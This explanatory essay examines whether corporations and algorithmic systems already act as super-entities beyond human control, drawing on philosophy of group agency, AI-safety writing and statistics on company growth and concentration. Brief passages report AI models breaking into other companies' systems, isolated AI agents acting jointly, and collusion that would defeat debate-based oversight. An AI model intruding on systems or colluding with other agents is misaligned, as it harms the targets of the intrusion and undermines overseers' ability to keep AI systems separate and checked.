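# Do corporations and algorithmic systems already act as super-entities beyond human control?

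## The claim, its origins and the terms it needs

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court under its own name. An algorithmic system is a program that makes or shapes decisions about people or markets with little human judgement in each case, such as the software that ranks posts on a social network or sets the price of an airline seat. Writers including computer scientists, novelists and political theorists have argued that large corporations, and more recently the programs they run, have become super-entities, meaning organisations or systems that act as one agent, gain power through their own operation and escape human control.

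Put fully, the claim has four parts.

1. Corporations and algorithmic systems act as agents, pursuing goals that need not be the goals of anyone inside them.
2. They gather power through feedback loops, so that each gain makes the next one easier.
3. People cannot control them.
4. All of this is true already and does not wait on some future technology.

Evidence for one part of the claim is not necessarily evidence for the rest. A small housing cooperative arguably acts as an agent, since it owns a building, signs contracts and pursues an aim through its committees, but it grows no richer over the decades and its members can dissolve it at a general meeting. Money in a savings account grows through a feedback loop, because interest earns interest, but nobody thinks the account has goals, and its owner can close it at any time. A traffic jam has no goals and accumulates nothing, yet no driver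 in it can end it. The word "already" adds a claim about timing, which can be true of one part and false of another. Someone may think that corporations have acted as agents for centuries but that the loss of control over them is yet to come, or may accept the whole claim as a forecast about advanced AI but deny that it describes anything that exists now.

### From Hobbes to "slow AI"

The comparison is older than the modern company. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes described the state as "an artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one, that people build for their own protection. Magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment its nerves, the riches of its members its strength, and laws "an artificial reason and will". Its soul is sovereignty, meaning that somebody rules. The Cambridge political theorist David Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, points out that Hobbes never credits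 the state with an intelligence of its own. It is no cleverer than the people in it, and Hobbes meant it to work even under a foolish ruler. Runciman calls the state's reach "superagency".

Commercial companies acquired a similar form through the law. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk of December 2017, dates the change to the period between 1553 and 1844. Before 1844 the founders of an English company needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. The Joint Stock Companies Act of that year let them register a company for a fee, as a legal person separate from its founders. By 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, saw a concentration of economic power able to compete with the state on equal terms, and thought the corporation might end by "possibly even superseding it as the dominant form of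 social organization". Their claim was about power, and they described the takeover only as a future possibility. The economist Luigi Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, quotes the passage at the start of his argument that corporate money and political power reinforce each other.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), came closer to the present claim. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (second edition, 1954) he wrote that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that its raw material is flesh and blood. He counted bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as machines, as literal-minded as any other. In the same chapter he discussed a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had imagined in a review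 of Wiener's work. Wiener thought it far too crude to take charge, but he feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to increase their control over everyone else.

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, moved from metaphor toward classification. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, took the definition of an agent from a leading AI textbook (anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators) and argued that large corporations meet it, along with governments, unions and churches. He cited Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as proof that the company and its founder were separate agents. He also argued that the corporations that survive competition are those that accumulate and protect wealth, that this wealth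 influences politics, and that politics makes the laws that define corporations. Kuipers left open whether humans still have the power to change those laws, though he thought a dystopian outcome avoidable.

In December 2017 Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, published a BuzzFeed essay, which New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future* (2022) excerpts at length. Chiang began with Elon Musk's scenario of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. He replied that people already live among machines that cannot step back and consider whether what they are doing is a good idea. "We just call them corporations," he wrote. A few days later Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AI's". He said that whatever a company makes, its implicit goal is revenue,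 which it needs to survive. He compared this to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because it has no other goal.

Boing Boing (2017) reported the talk as another statement of a view that Stross, Chiang and the post's author shared, but Chiang claimed less than Stross. Chiang granted that corporations "don't operate autonomously" and said he worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. Stross said that a company can do without even its chief executive. He also noted that the typical life of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, mainly because companies eat one another. That is hard to reconcile with an entity that nothing can stop. When the car industry alone did not fit his model, he added oil, road building and accident insurance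 and spoke of a paperclip-maximising ecosystem. Each addition makes it harder to say that a single agent is acting.

Economists were unimpressed by Chiang's essay; Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) called it "an incoherent mess". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave a more useful reply in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and a future superintelligence would both be non-human optimisers. Facebook, for example, consists entirely of people who know the worth of offline friendship, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He rejected Chiang's inference that fear of AI is therefore only capitalists' projection. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argued, but nobody concludes from this that there will never be fusion power. His objection applies equally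 in the other direction, since a likeness between corporations and an imagined uncontrollable AI does not show that corporations are uncontrollable.

Runciman's book gave the comparison its fullest history. He argues that modern states and corporations differ from ancient ones because people can copy their form from place to place, so that countries as different as Denmark and South Korea both prosper by it. He calls the transformation that followed the "First Singularity". But he also says that states and corporations have not yet been able to fully escape their human make-up, and that thinking machines may change this. A reviewer in the New Statesman complained that his detached tone sounds like political quietism.

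By 2026 the argument could draw on real incidents, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that AI models of theirs had broken into other companies' systems. An opinion piece in Common Dreams discussed these disclosures and likened the superintelligence that people fear to a corporate boardroom running at higher speed. Senator Bernie Sanders had spoken of a runaway train with no brakes, and the piece replied that the train has owners who can be named. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) instead treats autonomous digital systems as one of four actors among whom institutions must divide power.

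Economists who follow Michael Jensen and William Meckling dispute the agency reading. Zingales reports that they see a firm as a "nexus of contracts" with no objectives or life apart from the parties to those contracts. Even those who favor the comparison disagree about whether anyone is in control. The philosopher Gabriele Contessa, whose argument appears in The Nation's *Welcoming Our Robot Overlords*, holds that top-down management becomes impossible beyond a certain size, whereas Wiener, Chiang and Common Dreams all say that identifiable people are in control.

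### Two senses of "super-entity"

"Super-entity" also has a narrower meaning, which causes confusion. In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) used it for a tight cluster of 147 companies, most of them financial, that largely own one another. A super-entity in this sense is a pattern of shareholdings, which a researcher with good enough records can identify without asking whether its members have ever acted together. The three researchers wrote that no study demonstrates or excludes that their super-entity has ever acted as a bloc. The four-part claim uses the word in the wider sense, which requires such joint action, among other things.

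### Power, feedback, alignment and control

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes that others oppose, through money, law, information or force. A landlord who can raise the rent despite a tenant's protests has power over that tenant.

In a feedback loop, the output of a process raises its own later input. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the loudspeaker's sound, the amplifier makes that sound louder, and the hall fills with a squeal. If the microphone is far enough away, each trip round the loop returns a fainter sound and the noise dies away. Engineers call the factor by which one trip multiplies the signal the loop gain. The signal grows unaided if the gain is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The second part of the claim therefore requires a loop in which profit buys influence and influence brings profit, with a gain high enough for the loop to sustain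 itself.

Alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour serves what people want. Wiener illustrated the gap between what people ask for and what they want with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and gets it from his son's employer as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Alignment is separate from control. A well-trained dog is aligned even off the lead, and a bad-tempered dog can be controlled with a strong lead without being aligned.

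The claim depends mostly on what "control" means, and writers on AI often leave the term undefined, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out. Their paper, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, defines being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, because no one can win it reliably. In the paper's example, someone who wants to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C must be able to choose the temperature and change that choice later. The equipment must repeatedly sense the room, decide what to do and act. The heating must be strong enough for the coldest night, a condition the paper, following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, calls requisite variety. The parts must also not work against each other, as they would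 if one unit heated the room while another cooled it. For a corporation or a program, the question becomes whether identifiable people can steer it, correct it or stop it in time to matter.

On this definition, control always belongs to someone at some level. A delivery driver controls the truck, while the company controls the route. A corporation can be in control without being conscious, as long as it can set goals and pursue them. A claim that control has been lost is therefore incomplete without identifying who lost it. A company may reliably achieve its goals while its customers and workers cannot achieve theirs. Chin and colleagues count partial losses by particular people and groups, so they can say that the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. The claim about super-entities needs a stricter sense of loss of control, in which no person or group can steer, correct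 or stop the system. If a few people can do so but most of those affected cannot, the right term is concentration of power.

### Is there anyone whose decision would reverse the course?

Loss of control differs from concentration of power in that no one's decision would reverse the course. Suppose a coach driver ignores the passengers and takes the mountain road. The passengers are powerless, but the driver could turn round, so this is concentration of power. If the brakes then fail on the descent, the driver is as helpless as everyone else, so this is loss of control. The remedies also differ, because passengers with a wilful driver need some means of overruling him, which would not help them after the brakes had failed.

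The question is harder to answer for real organisations than for coaches. A chief executive may have the authority to change course but know that the board would dismiss anyone who tried. The next question is whether the board could make the change, and then whether the large shareholders, regulators, courts or legislature could. If any of these bodies could make a decision and have it last, that body has the power to change course, even if it is unlikely to use it. But if anyone who tried would be replaced by someone who restored the old course, no decision could reverse anything, and control would be lost even though people held every position. Chiang's remark that capitalism does not reward executives for using their insight suggests this possibility but does not establish it.

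To have control, a group must also be able to reach a decision together. A parliament can reverse a policy because it has a procedure for deciding. Motorists in a jam could clear it by moving in concert, but they have no way of deciding to, and Chin and colleagues therefore count a group that cannot come together to choose goals as one that has lost control. Kuipers's question about the laws also concerns a group's ability to act together. Legislatures can rewrite company law on paper, and which of the two conditions holds depends on whether they still can in practice. The answer may also change over time. The thesis of gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues put forward in 2025, holds that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing them.

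## When a group or a set of programs counts as one agent

A group can be a super-entity only if sentences like "Germany wants a treaty" or "Toyota has a new strategy" are literally true, or nearly so. Most readers take such sentences as shorthand for what certain ministers or managers want. But if a company is only a name for its members, it cannot pursue a goal that none of them holds.

### The corporate decision structure

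The philosopher Peter French made the best-known case for corporate agency in his 1979 article "The Corporation as a Moral Person". He distinguished organisations from mere collections of people. A bus queue is just the people standing in it, whereas a company remains the same company after its staff, directors and shareholders have all changed. French attributed the difference to the corporate internal decision structure, which consists of an organisation chart that sets out who has authority over what, and procedures and policies that let people recognise whether a decision counts as the company's.

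Suppose a manager signs for a new warehouse. The organization chart gives the manager authority over sums of that size, the purchase went through the usual approvals, and it fits a standing policy of expansion. The signature is then also the company's act. If the same manager signs for a private yacht, that is not the company's act. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), the company's structure subordinates individual people's intentions and combines them into a corporate decision.

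Fourie regards Manuel Velasquez's objection as the strongest sustained objection to French. Velasquez argued that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation only carries out and shapes what they intend. He later added that a person literally has intentions, because a person has a conscious mind to hold them. A company has them only "as if", either because its behaviour resembles a person's or because some authority, usually the law, requires everyone to treat it as though it had them.

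Other critics complain that the official organization chart seldom matches how companies really make decisions. French's defenders could redraw the structure to fit actual practice. But if the structure includes whatever insiders do, then the yacht is a corporate purchase too, and the theory no longer separates the company's acts from those of its employees.

### Three directors and one project

The philosophers List and Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), defend a less demanding definition of an agent. On their definition, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to process these states and act on them. It does not have to be conscious. In a firm, accounts and market reports could represent how things are, targets could represent how the firm would like them to be, and committees could process both and act on them.

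A company's beliefs cannot simply be whatever most of its directors believe, as a voting puzzle shows. Suppose a board of three has agreed to approve a project only if it is both safe and profitable. Ana thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but will lose money, and Chloe thinks it will make money but is unsafe.

| | Safe? | Profitable? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
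| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three directors holds consistent views, but the majority views contradict each other. Most directors think the project is safe, most think it is profitable, and all think that safe and profitable projects should go ahead, yet most think this one should not. The board therefore needs a procedure for deciding. If it votes on the conclusion, it rejects the project and cannot give a reason that a majority accepts. If it votes on the premises and lets the conclusion follow, it approves a project that two directors oppose for good reasons already on record.

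The board can even approve a project that no director would approve. This can happen if there is a third condition, that the project be legal, and each of the three directors doubts a different condition. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the board approves the project.

List and Pettit also proved a general theorem, which resembles Kenneth Arrow's older result about voting on preferences. It shows that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on linked questions if it gives members equal weight, treats all propositions alike and accepts every consistent combination of individual views. A board that wants to stand by its earlier judgements must therefore let some of its judgements depart from what its members think. This is a large part of the case that group agents exist over and above their members.

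The board's approval still follows mechanically from three votes and a rule that the directors adopted. If Ben sees what is coming, he can defeat the project alone by voting insincerely that it is unsafe. Ben and Chloe together can vote to change the rule, if the bylaws allow it. The board's judgement is distinct from its members' judgements, but it depends on them going along with the procedure at every meeting. Pettit (2023) names the acquiescence of individuals as one of five elements of group agency, along with flexibility of purpose, an authorised voice, the construction of that voice and a capacity for commitment.

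It is also unclear how a group becomes an agent in the first place. Pettit holds that individuals form a group agent by undertaking to reason at the collective level. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling because undertaking something seems already to require an agent. The founding of a company suggests a way out, though perhaps not a complete one. Each founder signs the articles of association as an individual, and the joint procedure takes effect with the last signature, so the process can start from separate agreements.

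### The firm as a nexus of contracts

In 1976 the economists Jensen and Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction, nothing more than a meeting point for contracts among individuals. Workers, lenders, suppliers, landlords and shareholders each make an agreement with "the company", which spares them from making thousands of agreements with one another. On this view, asking what a firm wants is like asking what the wheat market wants. The price of wheat moves as though somebody were balancing supply against demand, even though nobody is doing so.

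The view explains much that is hidden by talk of corporate goals. Managers and shareholders want different things, so managers spend shareholders' money on their own comfort, and shareholders pay for auditors and bonus schemes to limit this. The view can also redescribe Kuipers's example of Apple and Steve Jobs as directors using their right to remove an executive. Kuipers grants that the agency of a tiny corporation is indistinguishable from that of its creators.

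The three directors are a harder case for the nexus view. With the third condition in place, the project goes ahead although nobody on the board wanted it. A defender of the view can correctly answer that the directors all agreed to the rule, which explains why the decision binds them. But to forecast what the company will do next, one has to follow the board's recorded judgements, because the directors' wishes would give the wrong answer.

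### Agency as successful prediction

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as one agent when a model that treats the group's joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what the group does. The definition leaves aside consciousness, shared intentions and what the members think of one another, so it applies to programs as well as people.

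The test compares two causal models. The detailed model contains every member, with its options and payoffs, and the simple model replaces the group with a single decision-maker. A function τ translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. Another function, ω, does the same for interventions, meaning changes imposed from outside, such as a tax. The simple model is a faithful abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers, applying y to the detailed model and translating the outcomes with τ gives the same probabilities as applying ω(y) to the simple model. A simple model that fits past behaviour but fails when conditions change therefore does not pass. The single decision-maker must also be rational in some stated sense. Jørgensen and colleagues usually require it to take the option with the highest expected payoff, given everything else.

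Their smallest example is a pair of programs. In actor-critic learning, a common way of training software by reward, the actor picks actions and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's payoff is the critic's prediction, and the critic's payoff depends on how close that prediction comes to the actual reward, so neither program's payoff is the reward itself.

Suppose there are two actions and two states of the world. State 0 yields a reward with probability 0.2 and state 1 with probability 0.9. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 with probability 0.8. An accurate critic predicts that the probability of reward is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 for action 0 and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If the two states' reward probabilities are swapped, the predictions become 0.69 and 0.34, so the actor takes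 action 0. A single agent interested only in reward would make the same choices, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this is true whatever the four probabilities are.

Their proof resolves a puzzle from earlier work. A standard method of reading incentives off a diagram suggests that neither program has any reason to influence the state of the world, yet the pair steers toward the rewarded state. The goal appears only when the two are considered together. The proof assumes that the critic has already learned to predict accurately, and it describes only where learning settles, not how it gets there.

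Without a further condition, anything would count as an agent. A stone is a perfectly rational agent if its goal is equally satisfied by anything that could happen. That description never makes a false prediction or a useful one. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would adopt different rules of behaviour in at least two circumstances. They show that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if every member follows a fixed rule, which would stay the same even if its consequences changed, so long as the simple model does not blur what the group can observe. A street of traffic lights on fixed timers may move cars along quickly, but it has no goal in this sense.

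A shared goal is also not enough to make a group one agent. Suppose two colleagues would each gain 2 if both switched to a new messaging program, 1 if both kept the old one and 0 if they used different programs. If each responds only to what the other is doing now, both may keep the old program indefinitely, since switching alone gains nothing. A single agent choosing for both would switch at once, so treating them as one agent gives the wrong prediction. The prediction is correct if each colleague decides on the assumption that the other will adapt. This counts against treating Stross's ecosystem of industries built around the car as one agent, because a common interest in more driving is not enough unless something lets the industries move together.

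### How voting rules change the answer

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured agency as a matter of degree. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each citizen benefits up to a point from their own country's pollution but is harmed by the world total, and each country votes on its pollution level. The researchers altered the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate them into the preferences of one actor per country. They then tested the single-actor model on 500 new changes against a crude baseline that always predicts pollution will stay the same. The errors below are averages, summed over the five countries.

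| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error, single-actor model | Error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the level with the highest total benefit wins | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

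The citizens were the same throughout, so the differences come from the rules. For the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the algebra guarantees an exact fit because the citizens' summed benefits have the same form as one actor's benefit. The small error there only reflects the network's imperfect learning. The median result is more informative, since nothing guaranteed it. The random-dictator result is harder to interpret. Each dictator is a coherent agent, but the country's choice jumps with every draw, and some of the error may be noise that no model could remove. The comparison is a proof of concept with invented countries, and running it on a real company would take much more data.

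The same test could expose collusion between AI systems. One proposal for supervising them has two models argue against each other before a judge, which works only if they remain opponents. If they colluded, they would in effect be one agent with some aim other than the truth. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had acted jointly. Joint action is weaker evidence of a single agent than passing the test would be, and so are matching price movements by pricing programs.

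### Are corporations superintelligent?

Kuipers called companies not just agents but intelligent agents. A company stores some knowledge in its databases and memos, and far more in the minds and habits of its staff. It draws inferences through business processes, in which colleagues check one person's proposal against the company's goals before anyone acts. But he thought that, unlike people, a company has no conscience, because it cannot feel guilt or shame, and no imagination, which is why Apple needed Jobs to envision its products.

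Whether companies are already superintelligent depends on the kind of superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes three. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice cannot do, much as people do work that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and works best on tasks that divide into parts. By the definition in EA Forum's *collective superintelligence*, such a system must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Existing companies are current cognitive systems, so none can qualify as one.

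A company can still far outperform any one person on tasks that can be split into parts small enough for one person to do. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI safety, places corporations closest to collective superintelligence and gives the example of designing every part of a smartphone. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example of Boeing, whose best airliner is surely far superior to anything one of its engineers could design alone.

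Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, focuses on tasks that can't be divided among people. A company that had to win at a strategy game would hire the best player it could find and play about as well as that player. Garry Kasparov once won an online chess game in which anyone could vote on the opposing moves. According to AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have arrived at general relativity.

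Asking many people and keeping the best idea helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten people's ideas then averages about 115, the best of a hundred about 125 and the best of a thousand about 132. These figures overstate the benefit, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. Miles's example is move 37 in the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to an expert observer, and a committee of Go players would have voted it down, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

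The point about recognition does not always hold for large companies, because they can find good options by trial and error. A gym chain, for example, could try hundreds of versions of its cancellation phone menu and keep whichever loses the fewest members. After enough rounds, it would have a menu that no employee designed and that nobody could have identified as good in advance. This works when results come quickly and are easy to count, as cancellations and sales are, but it helps little with a decision that a company makes only once. A commenter on the AISafety.info article goes further, suggesting that clever enough organisation might let many human minds emulate a deeper one, but acknowledges that nobody knows how far the idea can go.

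Combining people into an organisation does not add their speeds together. Miles compares a company to a disk in the post, which carries an enormous amount of data but takes days to arrive. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at human speed, but the organisation contributes only procedures it worked out months or years earlier. Miles argues that this slowness is one reason governments can sometimes keep up with corporations.

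The other reply to the comparison is that companies rely on people, whose interests, Arbital notes, do not always align. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal prosecution. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, most of the benefit would go to people other than those who took the legal risk. Even a tobacco company is made up entirely of humans, who might refuse to act if its interests required their own destruction. This does limit companies, but less than it may seem, since employees have gone along with a great deal that harmed only outsiders. The limit also depends on people doing the work, which may change in AI-run companies.

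### Agency and power

A group can be an agent and still have little power, like the small housing cooperative. Large-scale harm also doesn't require an agent. Frightened depositors can ruin a bank in a day, although each acts alone and there is nobody to negotiate with. In the pollution simulation, countries under random dictators polluted the world whether or not anyone could model them as single actors.

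Agency changes how an organisation uses the power it has. A group agent can keep pursuing an aim after the people who chose it have left, and can look for another route when a law blocks the first. It also reacts to consequences, which makes it easier to govern. When the researchers changed the citizens' preferences, they could predict what the countries with median voting would do, but not what the countries under random dictators would do. Regulators rely on the same predictability when they fine a company.

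Legal status is a separate question from agency. Fourie points out that newborns are legal persons although they cannot make contracts, and a dummy company is a legal person although its owner makes every decision. After the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision widened companies' right to spend money on political speech, some philosophers and lawyers told French that his work on corporate agency had laid the groundwork for it. He answered that a company speaks only for itself, not for its members, and that its employees and shareholders already have protected speech.

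The procedures that make a company an agent also let outsiders see where its decisions come from. A court can order named officers to act, and shareholders can replace directors, because the organisation chart lists them. The changes that courts and shareholders make this way may not last.

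## How ordinary company growth looks and which tests would show something more

A court order or a shareholder vote has little lasting effect on a company that keeps regaining its old position. According to the super-entity claim, such a company recovers because of feedback, in which profit buys influence and influence brings more profit. But companies also become large, and stay large, for ordinary reasons. Luck alone turns a group of identical companies into a few very large companies and many small ones, and large companies often produce more cheaply than small ones. Evidence for the claim has to show size or staying power beyond what luck and cheaper production would bring about.

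### Giants made by luck

In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat offered a simple account of why companies differ so much in size. He assumed that a company's percentage growth does not depend on its size or on its growth the year before, and that companies do not affect one another (Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, 1997, *Scaling behavior in economics*). Economists call this proportional growth, or Gibrat's law.

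Suppose four companies each start at 100, and every year each has an equal chance of growing by 22% or shrinking by 18%. If good and bad years fall evenly across the four, then after two years one company has had two good years and stands at 149, two have had one of each and are back at 100, and one has had two bad years and is down to 67. The largest company now holds 36% of the total instead of 25%, although none of the four had better products or managers. Another good year would also add more to it than to any of the others, because 22% of 149 is more than 22% of 100 or 67.

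With thousands of companies, a formula gives the result. Let σ be the yearly spread, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a company's size. A σ of 0.2 means that a typical year moves a company up or down by roughly 20%. After t years the logarithms of size form a bell curve with standard deviation σ√t, and the top 1% of companies hold this share of the total:

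share = Φ(σ√t − 2.33)

Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below x, and 2.33 is the point that only 1% of companies exceed. The term σ√t appears because large companies hold more of the dollars, so counting dollars instead of companies shifts the curve up by σ√t standard deviations. Growth common to all companies doesn't affect the shares.

| Years since all companies were equal | Share of the top 1%, with σ = 0.2 |
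|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 9% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 37% |

Denrell, Fang and Liu argue in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* (2015) that models based on chance should count as real explanations. Studies that try to predict growth from a company's characteristics account for little of it, so treating growth as nearly random is close to the truth. Good years still have causes, but those causes do not favour any particular company.

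Real companies depart from Gibrat's assumptions. Amaral and colleagues report that the growth of large companies fluctuates less than that of small ones, probably because large companies are more diversified. The sizes of the largest companies therefore spread apart more slowly, which by itself makes the figures for 50 and 100 years too high.

The formula also leaves out company births and deaths. Suppose 7% of companies disappear at random each year, newcomers replace them, and total size stays constant. If newcomers start at average size, the largest 1% end up with 7% to 8% of the total, since few companies last long enough for a long run of luck. If newcomers start at a tenth of the average, survivors take over most of the business of the companies that disappear, and the share of the largest 1% settles at about 70%. At a hundredth, it settles above 96%, although getting there could take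 many centuries. Luck can therefore produce almost any degree of concentration, depending on how small new companies are. *Schumpeterian Dynamism or Socialization* (Van Esbroeck, 2025) proposes the same combination of random exit and random proportional growth to explain the sizes of the largest real companies.

### Savings that come with size

The other ordinary cause is economies of scale: the cost of each unit falls as output rises. Suppose an accounting program costs $10 million to write and $1 a year per customer to support. A company with 100,000 customers must charge each one $101 to break even in the first year, while a company with 10 million customers must charge only $2. The larger company can charge $20, make a profit and take its rival's customers, which lowers its cost per customer further.

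This is a feedback loop, since size brings more size, but it involves no influence over governments or escape from anyone's control. It stops when most people who want the product have it, or when the company becomes too hard to manage. A feedback loop in a company's growth therefore supports the super-entity claim only if it works through power over other people.

Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025), in *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, found that economies of scale can have effects lasting a century. They traced the origins of the largest American manufacturing and mining companies on lists from 1917, 1955 and 2018. On all three lists, the founding dates cluster between 1880 and 1920. The median company was 30 years old in 1917, 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018.

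They explain this with a model in which a new, capital-heavy technology that rewards large-scale production became cheaper to adopt in the late nineteenth century. Early adopters became more efficient with practice, which gave them a modest lead over later arrivals. Two other explanations did not fit, because fast market growth would have made companies from the 1960s the most common, and rising costs of entry produced so much turnover in the model that the 1955 and 2018 lists had no companies in common. Germany's largest industrial companies have an age pattern similar to America's, but Britain's do not, which makes national regulation or wartime arms spending an unlikely cause. American retailers have no dominant generation either, perhaps because rivals can copy a shop more easily than a steelworks.

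*The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits* (Frank and Gao, 2025) studies listed American companies from 1971 to 2022, excluding banks and utilities. Large companies pulled ahead of the median company because they cut their running costs further and gained more from falling interest rates. Frank and Gao do not explain why investors came to favour large companies more than before, so influence could be part of the reason.

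### A century of rising concentration

The best long record of corporate concentration comes from American tax returns. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses digitised yearly tables from 1918 to 2018 in which the tax authority sorted corporations by size. Since the early 1930s, the share of corporate assets held by the top 1% of corporations has risen from 70% to 97%, and the share held by the top 0.1% has risen from 47% to 88%.

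However, the top 1% grew from about 4,600 companies in 1930 to 58,000 in 2010, as the number of US corporations rose from about 463,000 to 5.8 million. The arrival of many tiny companies could raise the share of the top 1% even if nothing changed among the big ones. To check for this, Kwon and colleagues compared the top 1% with the top 10% and followed a fixed number of companies. Concentration rose on these measures as well. In manufacturing, the 100 largest companies held about 20% of assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s.

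Luck could account for much of the shape of these figures. If the logarithms of company size follow a bell curve, the top 0.1% should have a share of about 41% when the top 1% has 70%, and about 87% when the top 1% has 97%. The top 0.1% actually had 47% and 88%. But for luck alone to produce that change in 87 years, with no companies opening or closing, the standard deviation of yearly logarithmic growth would have to be about 0.33 instead of 0.2.

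The timing is harder to attribute to luck, because luck would raise concentration in all industries together. Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose mainly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mainly after the 1970s in services, retail and wholesale. This fits a technology that made large-scale production profitable in some industries earlier than in others. In a short summary of their work, they suggest that better technology may have made large organisations easier to manage, or that winner-take-all effects may have grown stronger, but they do not claim to have established a cause.

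Profitability shows no such long-run trend. Profit as a share of sales collapsed in the Depression, rebounded in the 1940s, declined until the 1980s and then rose slightly. The top 1% of corporations earned higher margins than the rest throughout, and the gap hardly changed. If large companies had been using their power to get better and better terms, their margins should have risen. This evidence is not decisive, because a company could spend its gains on expansion, salaries or politics. Kwon and colleagues also warn that concentration is a poor measure of market power. National concentration can rise while customers in each town gain more choice, as happens when two regional chains expand into each other's territory.

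### How long companies last

A rising share for the top 1% would be better evidence for the claim if the same companies stayed in the top 1%. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets from 1950 to 2009. A company's first sales report counted as its birth and its last as its death. A company's chance of disappearing in the next year was nearly the same whatever its age, and half of any group was gone after about a decade.

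The half-life estimate depends on how one treats companies that were still alive in 2009. Counting only companies that were born and died within the period gives 7 years, which is too short because it leaves out the survivors. Methods that include them give 10.5 to 12 years.

The constant death rate counts against the idea that corporate power compounds. If each year of success made the next one safer, old companies would die less often than young ones. Size does offer some protection, since Daepp and colleagues found that companies with larger initial sales lived longer.

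Mergers and acquisitions were the most common cause of these deaths, accounting for 45.1%, while bankruptcy accounted for only 4.5%. Another 3.5% of the companies went into liquidation, 15.2% lost their listing and 2.8% went private. The remaining deaths had other causes, most of which the data do not specify.

It is therefore unclear whether a merged company "dies" in any useful sense. Its factories, brands and most of its staff usually carry on under a new owner, and Daepp and colleagues note that such companies often persist within others. Whether mergers count as deaths greatly changes the half-life. Suppose half of all companies vanish within 10.5 years and each cause of disappearance acts independently at a constant rate. The half-life rises to about 19 years if mergers do not count as deaths, and to about 130 years if only bankruptcy and liquidation count, though the second figure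 is too high if some of the unexplained exits were failures.

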